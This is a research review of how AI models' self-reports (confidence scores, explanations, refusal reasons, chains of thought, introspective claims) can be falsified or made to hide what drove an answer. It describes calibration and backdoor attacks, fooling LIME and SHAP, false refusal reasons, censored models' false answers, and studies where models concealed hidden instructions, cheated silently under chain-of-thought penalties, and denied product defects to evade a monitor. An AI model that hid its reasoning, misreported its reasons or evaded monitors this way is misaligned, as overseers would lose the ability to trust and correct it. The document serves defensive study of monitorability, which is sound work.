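A lender might want to turn away applicants from one neighbourhood even though its model correctly predicts that most of them would repay. Refusing them openly would look like discrimination, so the lender could train the model to report 58% confidence for these applicants and require 80% for approval. It would then tell each applicant that the model was too uncertain to approve the loan. An audit of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because its predictions would be the same as before.

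Rabanser and colleagues propose checking the model's calibration on a reference dataset for which the auditor knows the correct answers. If the model's confidence is 58% for a group of applicants but 95% of its answers are right, someone may have deliberately lowered its confidence. The institution could still cheat by making up the numbers or showing the auditor a different model. To prevent this, the institution must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the confidence came from the deployed model without revealing the model's weights.

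The check works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted applicants, and the auditor may also have to look at them separately. Suppose the model reports 58% confidence for 200 reference cases. For 180 of them, the uncertainty is genuine and the model is right 58% of the time. The other 20 are from the targeted neighbourhood, and the model is right in 95% of those. Its accuracy over all 200 cases would be 61.7%, only 3.7 points above its stated confidence. An auditor who looked only at the total might miss the 37-point gap for the targeted applicants.

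### Defences

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The evidence conflicts on whether this also protects confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on one adversarially trained classifier, and the results suggested that the training gave no significant protection.

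Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached the more encouraging conclusion that training image classifiers to resist ordinary attacks (adversarial training) also makes their uncertainty estimates more secure. They tested classifiers that other researchers had trained this way, measuring the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce by altering an input within a fixed limit. An underconfidence attack aims for the top of this range, and an overconfidence attack for the bottom. Their theoretical analysis also suggests that adversarial training narrows the range.

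These findings may be compatible, because a narrower range limits how far confidence can move but doesn't necessarily keep the answers in the same order of confidence. If a model is 62% confident in a right answer and 60% confident in a wrong one, an attacker can reverse their order with a slight change, which is what Galil and El-Yaniv's attack exploits. Adversarial training may therefore work better against attacks meant to push confidence to an extreme than against those meant to reorder answers.

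Adversarial training also leaves a model less confident than it should be, according to Ledda and colleagues' analysis. A calibration check might then find a gap between confidence and accuracy in an honest developer's model, so auditors would need other evidence before concluding that someone had faked the uncertainty.

Using several models together helps a little. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a single ResNet50 classifier without access to its internals, the average error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. For a group of five models, it rose from 6.4% to 38.1%. Ledda and colleagues also describe two defences designed specifically for confidence, both from earlier work on image classifiers by Obadinma and others. One trains the model on attacks that target its confidence, and the other adjusts the scores afterwards, moving low ones into a higher range.

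For verbal confidence, Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the sentences added to Llama-3-8B's system prompt. Two altered the prompt to try to disrupt the attack, one by paraphrasing the prompt and the other by making random changes to several copies and combining the results. Both often changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack. On StrategyQA, for instance, paraphrasing raised confidence by 24.8 points when the model gave only an answer and a percentage.

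Paraphrasing could also make an attack worse. On MedMCQA, the added sentence alone had lowered confidence by less than one point, but after paraphrasing, confidence was 34.5 points below its original level. The other two defences tried to filter out suspicious prompts, one by looking for improbable text and the other for gibberish. In eight of the nine settings tested, each missed most of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence.

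Backdoors were also hard to remove. Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B, where the backdoor originally worked on every test question. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, and deleting words that looked out of place reduced it only to 98%. The most effective defence removed the 20% of the model's weights closest to zero, but the backdoor still worked 76.8% of the time. A calibration check would catch the backdoor only if the reference questions contained the trigger.

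## Can a model's reasons for an answer or a refusal be falsified?

A model can explain its decision in words, or separate software can analyse the model and calculate which parts of the input mattered. Only the model's own explanation is a self-report, but researchers have attacked calculated explanations since at least 2017, and their experiments show most clearly how an explanation can change while the decision stays the same.

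### Redrawing an importance map

A feature-importance map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's label. The simplest method calculates how much the classifier's score for that label would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Someone who moved the highlighted area could send the needle to the wrong place, even if the diagnosis was right.

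They tested 512 photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. They looked for changes too small to notice that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the label. In a photograph of a truck, the attack moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Random noise of the same size also disrupted the maps, replacing on average more than 70% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important, although the deliberate attacks did considerably more damage.

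To see why this is possible, suppose a model has two inputs and its score is the larger one. If the inputs are 0.70 and 0.69, the score is 0.70 and only the first input matters, because a slight change to the second does not affect the score. If an attacker lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the score is still 0.70, but only the second input matters. Image classifiers have many such switching points and many thousands of pixels to adjust, so an attacker can usually find a switching point nearby. A model in which each input's weight never changed would not be vulnerable to this attack.

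An attacker can even choose the new map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map for a cat. Their attack searches for an altered image *x*′ that minimises

‖*h*(*x*′) − *t*‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²

where *h* is the map, *t* is the map the attacker wants, *g* is the classifier's output and *x* is the original image. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No label changed, and the classifier's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

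Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attack can change the simplest kind of map. The limit is higher where the surface of constant output curves more sharply, and it curves most at switching points. Their defence smooths out these points when calculating the map. In the two-input example, the first input's importance becomes 1/(1 + e^(−β(*a* − *b*))), where *a* and *b* are the inputs and a lower β means more smoothing. With β at 1, the attack moves the first input's importance only from 50.25% to 49.75%, instead of from 100% to 0%. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but they found this much harder. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

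Another defence is to combine the maps from several methods. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives an example in which an attack fooled one method but had much less effect on the average of several.

As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the map still correctly describes how the classifier responds to the altered image, so these attacks don't strictly falsify it. The map misleads people because they can't see that the image has changed.

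### Models that look fair when tested

A dishonest developer can also build a model whose explanations look innocent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this for two popular explanation tools. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by making many altered copies of a case, recording the model's response to each, and fitting a simpler model to the responses. The copies often look unlike real cases; one might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of convictions.

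Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real cases from altered copies. They then combined a biased model *f* with a harmless one, ψ:

- If the case looks real, use *f*.
- If it looks like an altered copy, use ψ.

The tools mostly receive outputs from ψ, while real people get decisions from *f*. One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and a biased model that predicted reoffending from race alone. After the attack, LIME ranked a made-up feature as the most important in every test case. In one example, the explanation's weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and its weight on the made-up feature went from zero to 0.42. The disguised model still made the same decisions as the biased one.

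SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy feature, the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in SHAP's ranking in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also changed 9% to 25% of the decisions, because the detector sometimes misclassified real people as altered copies. A regulator could defeat the attack by testing the model with cases that the detector can't distinguish from real ones.

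### Explanations in the model's own words

Attackers have more ways to falsify explanations from language models, because these explanations are ordinary text. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes attackers who make wrong answers more convincing by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model, or, without affecting the model, using intermediary software to rewrite the explanation before the user sees it.

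In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a version of the prediction test for chains of thought to measure how informative models' explanations are when nobody tampers with them. A second model predicted how the first would answer a case that differed from the original in one or two details, such as a patient's age. It predicted once without seeing the first model's explanation and once after reading it.

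The researchers ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictor models. They measured the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produced, (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*), where *A* is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and *B* their accuracy without it. For example, a rise from 80% to 85% is a quarter of the possible improvement.

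Every model's explanations helped, producing between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They helped more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, beyond plausible reasons that any model could give.

However, some explanations misled all five predictors. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and about 7% for the frontier models of early 2026. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

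Although that looks like a hidden bias, most of the misleading explanations probably had a different cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age didn't. Some models also answer the same question differently on different attempts, which no explanation could fully predict.

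Nobody was attacking the models in this study, and the paper leaves open how faithful explanations would be if a model tried to hide its reasoning. The study also measures an average, which could easily miss a narrow attack. GPT-5.2's explanations were highly misleading in 7.7% of cases, with an error range of 7.0% to 8.5%. An attacker could have falsified another 50 of the 7,000 explanations, perhaps all on one topic, and the rate would have stayed within that range.

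Models are worse at saying what would have changed their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to edit a case just enough to reverse their own prediction. The edits usually reversed it but were far larger than necessary. For example, a model might truthfully tell a loan applicant that an income of $200,000 would be enough for approval, but that doesn't help the applicant much if the model would also approve the loan at $41,000.

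Whoever writes a prompt can also make a model's explanation more convincing and less accurate at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tried a prompt that guided models to give a rationale first. Although the prompt wasn't an attack, it brought the models' explanations closer to the reasons people gave while making them less faithful to the models' own decisions.

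### "I cannot", "I may not" and "I do not know"

A refusal can also come with a false reason. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant about safety complaints, and a hidden rule forbids it to discuss them. If the assistant says it isn't allowed to answer, the employee can ask a manager, but if it falsely says it knows of no complaints, the employee may stop looking.

| Stated reason | What would make it true | How to test it |
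|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | The model lacks the skill, tool or access | See whether it does the same task in other conditions |
| "I may not" | A rule caused the refusal | Remove the rule and see whether the model answers |
| "I do not know" | The model lacks the information | Require an answer and check whether it is right |

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the largest recent count of models' reasons for refusing, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% called the request wrong or harmful, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed a lack of ability or knowledge. Claims of inability would probably be more common for ordinary requests. The study classified the stated reasons but did not test whether they were true, so if a model refused because of a company rule but called the request unethical, that would count as an ethical refusal.

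Other work has found false reasons that nobody deliberately planted. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) examines models that can answer a question without a tool but say they can't when an unnecessary one is available. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that seemed to present policy limits as inability, but notes that a keyword filter or a real lack of information could explain part of the pattern.

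Some evidence suggests that a model's refusal is determined before the reason for it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the activations behind refusals for lack of knowledge with those behind refusals for safety. The two types shared a dominant pattern, which later processing made specific to one type. If the refusal does come first, an attacker might be able to change the reason without changing the refusal, although the study didn't test this.

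Training can teach a model to claim ignorance. Developers who want a model to forget something sometimes train it to give stock replies. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists many of these, including a claim that the information wasn't in the training data, which is a false self-report if the information was there.

### Censored models

The clearest evidence of developers training models to give false accounts comes from Chinese models that anyone can download. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied how these models answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused, changed the subject or made false claims. Qwen3-32B usually gave false answers about Uyghurs but occasionally answered truthfully.

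The researchers wrote 960 questions and kept 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, so the results overstate how often it gives false answers in general. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an OpenAI model and checked with a Google one. On these questions, 37% of Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted at least one fact, as did 45% of those from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

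A model that gives a false answer may not know the true one. To test this, Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. They then asked each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model's score rose from 26% to 73% of the facts. The honesty examples didn't contain these facts, so the model must already have known them. Other methods worked on larger models, raising DeepSeek-R1's score from 26% to as much as 92%.

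The gains don't necessarily mean that the models learned to be honest. Training on ordinary chat data also made their answers more truthful, perhaps because it undid some of the censorship. No method eliminated false answers.

The researchers also asked each model whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The answer is a self-report, unlike most of these falsehoods, which are about history and politics. In a separate test, they showed the model the same reply as if another model had written it. They scored the judgements by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false replies the model judged false and the share of true replies it judged true. Guessing would score 50%.

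| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the reply as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Judging the reply as its own | 75.3% | 34.4% |

The smaller model could usually recognise its false replies, but not when asked about its own conduct. It then admitted to 20.5% of its false replies and wrongly called 51.6% of its true ones inaccurate, so an auditor would have been right more often by assuming the opposite of its answers. The 51.6% figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The experiment had no otherwise identical model without the censorship training, so it is unclear how much of the failure that training caused. Still, the result shows that a model can be much worse at answering direct questions about its own reply than at judging the text.

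### The missing experiment

Very little research directly attacks the reasons models give for refusing. The closest studies examine either false reasons that arise by accident or training that changes both the reason and the answer. An attack on the reason alone would leave the model refusing the same requests but giving false explanations.

To show that an attack can falsify a model's reasons for refusing, an experiment would first need refusals with a known cause. Suppose a model's instructions forbid it to discuss a planned merger whose details are in its files. The researchers ask 200 questions about the merger, and the model refuses 190 of them, citing the rule. When they remove the rule, it answers those 190 questions correctly, which shows that the rule caused the refusals and that the model had the information. They then restore the rule and apply the attack. The attack succeeds if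 the model still refuses the same 190 questions but now says it has no information. If it refuses only 120 of them, or starts refusing others, the attack has changed its behavior as well as its stated reason.

Parts of this design already exist. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) lets models decline questions, then makes them answer the ones they declined. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trains models on the refusal statement, the reason for it, or both, so researchers can change one part at a time. The experiment would also need an unattacked copy of the model for comparison.

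If the attack used fine-tuning, it would be hard to tell whether the model was knowingly hiding the rule. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training a model to say false things may only teach it a reflex. That would be enough to mislead the employee asking about safety complaints, but a method that exposes deliberate concealment might miss the reflex, because the model might not intend to conceal anything.

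## Can the written reasoning be made to hide what drove the answer?

A chain of thought comes before the answer and often helps the model reach it, while an explanation given afterwards may simply be reasons that fit the answer. But the chain of thought regularly leaves out things that changed the answer, even when nobody is attacking the model. An attacker can make these omissions worse, and so can a developer by accident.

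### Unmentioned hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier studies showing that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. In May 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

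Young ran a larger version of this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. A judge model reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

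Models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge more. Overall, models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test, including the choice of judge. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints according to one judge, but 98.9% according to a combination of keyword matching and three other judges. The test is therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how faithful reasoning is in general.

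People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Right answers, invalid steps

The hint test checks for omissions, but not whether the model's written steps actually lead to its answer, which is hard to check automatically in ordinary text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial word problems in which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use.

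A small model trained only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations was then tested on harder problems. On the hardest, which needed 23 operations, it got 58% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. In one example, a step should add two kinds of organ in a manatee. Using the number of manatees in each salt marsh instead would give the same total, because both numbers happen to be 21, so someone checking only the sums would miss the mistake.

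Other models trained on lightly scrambled solutions answered about as accurately as the first model, but none of their written reasoning passed the checker.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that they did not measure faithfulness. A model might calculate an answer correctly but write down the wrong steps, or it might really make the mistakes it writes down. Their models were also tiny by current standards. But the study shows that a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning above it is correct, especially on problems harder than those in training.

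### How researchers measure monitorability

Incomplete reasoning can still help a monitor. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) cites a March 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95% of the reward hacking, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

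The most widely used measure of monitorability comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe its three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** can the monitor tell that a hint, or some other change to the input, influenced the model?
- **Process:** when the answer is right, does the reasoning contain a valid route to it? *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses physics questions for this, with the necessary theorems marked.
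- **Outcome:** does the reasoning reveal a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution?

Intervention tests improve on the simple hint test by asking each question many times. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 runs without it. The hint must then be responsible for at least 60 of the 80. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 48 of the 80, Guan and colleagues put its sensitivity at 48/60, or 80%. In general, the sensitivity is

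min(1, *q*/*R*), where *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, and *q* is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. A monitor could get a high sensitivity by flagging everything, so the full score also counts false alarms. It multiplies the sensitivity by √(*t*₁*t*₀), where *t*₁ is the share of runs the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the model saw the hint but gave another answer, and *t*₀ is the share it leaves unflagged when there was no hint. If both are 90%, the score in the example is 0.72. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that this kind of score also has the advantage of separating how easy a model is to monitor from how often it misbehaves.

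Fu and colleagues prove that 80% is the highest detection rate the monitor could have in this example. The model would have given some of the 80 hinted answers anyway, and up to 20 of the monitor's 48 detections could be of those answers. If all 20 were, the monitor caught only 28 of the 60 answers that the hint caused, or 47%. The true rate is somewhere between 47% and 80%, and it can't be determined more precisely from the data.

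Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), and other developers have begun to use the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses separate runs to choose the questions and to score them, so that questions where the hint seemed powerful only by chance don't distort the result.

### When the model needs its reasoning

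Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model can't find the answer without it, because the model then has to write out the steps it uses. If the model can produce the answer without those steps, it can write any reasoning beforehand.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time, sampled the model's answers many times and measured how often it still reached the right diagnosis. In cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of being right without a chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right diagnoses on average, but the model almost never acknowledged this in its reasoning. A field in the records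 about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, again with almost no acknowledgement.

The study shows that a model can need its reasoning for one part of a problem and omit from that reasoning something else that affects the answer. It doesn't show how often larger models would omit signs of misconduct, because the influences it tested were harmless and its models had at most 31 billion parameters.

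*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this can happen. Suppose a coding model is equally likely to write in Python or JavaScript, and equally likely to solve the task honestly or rig its program to pass the tests. Its reasoning always names the language but never mentions rigging. The reasoning then shares one bit of information with the output, because it reveals which of the two languages the model used. But a monitor reading it to detect rigging would still be right only half the time.

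The general rule is

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

where *X* is the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property of the output that the monitor wants to predict. The left side is all the information that the reasoning shares with the output. The first term on the right is the part that helps the monitor, and the second is everything else. In the example, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1. If the left side were zero, the reasoning couldn't help with any question about the output, so shared information is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because all of it may be about something that the monitor doesn't care about.

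A monitor may fail even when the reasoning contains the right information. It may misinterpret the reasoning and wrongly predict what the model will do, or it may predict the action correctly but not identify it as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models.

### What an attack can corrupt

An attack can change what the reasoning contains, whether the model writes any, or whether the answer follows from it.

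| Target of the attack | What a reader sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Reasoning with planted errors, or with the real influence left out | Checking each step; for omissions, rerunning the question without the suspected influence |
| Presence | Little or no reasoning | The gap itself, if the model normally reasons |
| Link to the answer | Sensible reasoning followed by an answer that doesn't fit it | Comparing the reasoning with the answer |

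*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors of the first two kinds. Some make a model skip its reasoning when a trigger appears. Others plant false steps or rules that the model follows to a wrong answer. Not all of these are attacks on a self-report. If a planted error leads to the wrong answer, the chain of thought is an accurate record of a bad calculation, and a careful reader could find the error. When a chain of thought leaves out the real influence, every written step may be sound, so the reader may have no error to find.

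Poisoned training can also disconnect a model's written reasoning from its answer. Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026) show in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* that a poisoned model can carry out a planted behaviour while its reasoning looks benign.

### Which hidden instructions come out

Whoever writes the system prompt can attack the content of a model's reasoning without training the model, by giving it an instruction and telling it not to mention its instructions. Shi and colleagues tested whether models conceal harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

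The experiment used 100 matched pairs of system prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the model the role of an expert, told it not to refer to its instructions and came with the same user question, but they differed in what they told the expert to do. In a pair about investing, one told the model to favour diversified retirement funds and the other told it to push the client towards a few stocks. Eight models answered each prompt four times, and a keyword search checked whether their reasoning mentioned the instructions or the ban on mentioning them.

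| Model | Mentions with a harmless instruction | Mentions with a harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (60 pairs) | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0% | 7.8% |

Most models mentioned their instructions somewhat more often when the instruction was harmful. After a correction for testing eight models, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

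The keyword search missed most of what the reasoning revealed. Shi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning alone and guess whether there was a hidden instruction and what it was. In harmful cases where the keyword search had found nothing, Gemini named the instruction's specific aim 82.1% of the time. When no instruction was present, its guesses matched the planned aim only 11.7% of the time. On a matched set of cases, it did better with the reasoning (80.6%) than with the final answer (58.2%), so the reasoning contained evidence that the answer did not. Gemini also detected harmful instructions more reliably than harmless ones in all eight models, including GLM-5.1, which had seemed good at hiding both.

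Changing a model's activations had a similarly shallow effect. As the researchers steered MiniMax-M2.5 further towards concealment, explicit mentions of its instructions fell from 43.8% to 21.9%, but Gemini flagged the reasoning about as often as before.

The harmful instructions may have stood out because they clashed with the expert role. An adviser who recommends a dangerous investment has to argue against ordinary professional advice. Shi and colleagues varied harm separately from conflict with the role, and found that the conflict explained the difference and harm added nothing measurable. An attacker might therefore do better with a harmful instruction that suits the role. The study used only instructions in prompts, so it doesn't show whether a behaviour learned in training would leave as many clues.

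### How training can hide the evidence

Developers can damage the reasoning without meaning to. Baker and colleagues had shown how useful a reasoning monitor could be, but they also tried using one during training to penalise bad thoughts. Under enough pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

This is unsurprising given how the rewards add up. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a test and loses one point if its reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating always works. Honest work averages 0.3 points, open cheating earns zero, and cheating without mentioning it earns one. The penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest.

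Anwar and colleagues produced this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve hard maths problems. The scoring program was deliberately flawed and accepted any negative number as a right answer. The model's reward also depended on a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked like a genuine attempt and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

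Besides a direct penalty, training on documents may also teach a model to disguise its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which a customer-support model learned from invented documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects. Later ones described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and said that the model would be shut down if caught. None of them contained an example of disguised reasoning. The trained model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials. This might interest an attacker who can only publish text on the web, but the researchers trained the model directly on the documents, which is a much stronger intervention.

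*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the chance to monitor reasoning "fragile". OpenAI's analysis of its accidental grading was reassuring, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, such damage could lead researchers who see a model misbehave to wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it didn't mean to. Developers could also pass the problem on to later models by using the reasoning to train them.

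### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

A monitor can look for a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer instead of reading the reasoning alone. Severi and colleagues scored monitors on how well they told poisoned responses from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored between 0.44 and 0.55. On the model Gemma-4-12B, monitors that also saw the final answer scored at least 0.92. Asking the model follow-up questions about its reasoning was much less reliable.

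This defence takes little effort and is a sensible default, but it only works when the reasoning and the answer disagree. In the thyroid experiment, the reasoning led to the diagnosis the model gave but left out the patient's sex. Comparing the two would also have missed the manatee mistake, where an invalid step still produced the right total. To catch omissions like these, the monitor needs data on how the model responds when someone changes the input.

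### Training models to be easier to monitor

Two papers from October 2026 try to improve the reasoning itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The training focuses on the least informative chains of thought and limits changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an output. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

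Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models with damaged reasoning:

- **Shortened reasoning:** They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete. On science questions, the new training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. It recovered 42.4% on a broader set of questions and 23.6% on competition maths.
- **Hidden cheating:** In a model that had learned to conceal rigged programs, the share that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.
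- **Concealed defects:** In the customer-support model, the share of false denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The paper's abstract describes this as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on competition maths. The training also changed what the models did. The programming model cheated in 26.6% of cases instead of 86.3%, and false denials by the customer-support model fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. Part of the improvement in monitorability therefore came from better behaviour rather than franker reasoning about the same behaviour.

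Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained models to describe how hints and other pressures affected them. They tried three training methods on three models and scored each result with three monitors, which gave 27 comparisons. Monitorability improved in all 27 on the most favourable reading of the data and in 26 on the least favourable. One monitor's score for Mistral Small rose from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100, while Qwen3.5-9B never gained more than about six points.

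Models that are easier to monitor don't necessarily behave better. In one test, a model has to market a privacy app that secretly collects user data, and the prompt says that poor sales would hurt its promotion. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it rejected the pressure to deceive, but it advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training, it still advertised the app's privacy, but wrote in its reasoning that it did so because of the pressure for downloads or promotion. All three monitors almost always missed the influence before training and detected it every time afterward. One of the training methods gives its highest reward when a model follows the pressure and says so, and none when it ignores the pressure, which could make the model easier to corrupt as well as easier to monitor.

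Neither paper shows that the gains would survive an attack. Fu and colleagues did not test models told to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor. They tested only whether monitors could detect outside influences, not whether monitors could follow a solution or spot cheating. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would last through further training or carry over to stronger agents whose reasoning had deteriorated naturally. That first question matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who can fine-tune such a model could try to undo what its developer taught it.

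## Can a model's claims about its inner states be manipulated?

Researchers can change what a model says about its inner states by altering its activations or training it further. It is harder to tell whether the new statement is false. An overseer can check a claim about a past action against a log, but no log records what a model noticed or felt. To show that a model's claim to be calm is false, an experimenter must first find out what state the model was in.

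### Creating a state to ask about

Lindsey's concept injection experiments get around this problem by creating the state, so the researcher knows what an accurate report would say.

A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model noticed anything. Injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", and that tendency alone could lead it to say that it was thinking about bread. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they detected an injected thought, and counted an answer as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) calls the general problem "causal bypassing", where an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without going through the state that the report describes.

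Lindsey tested this with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer (stage of processing). In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

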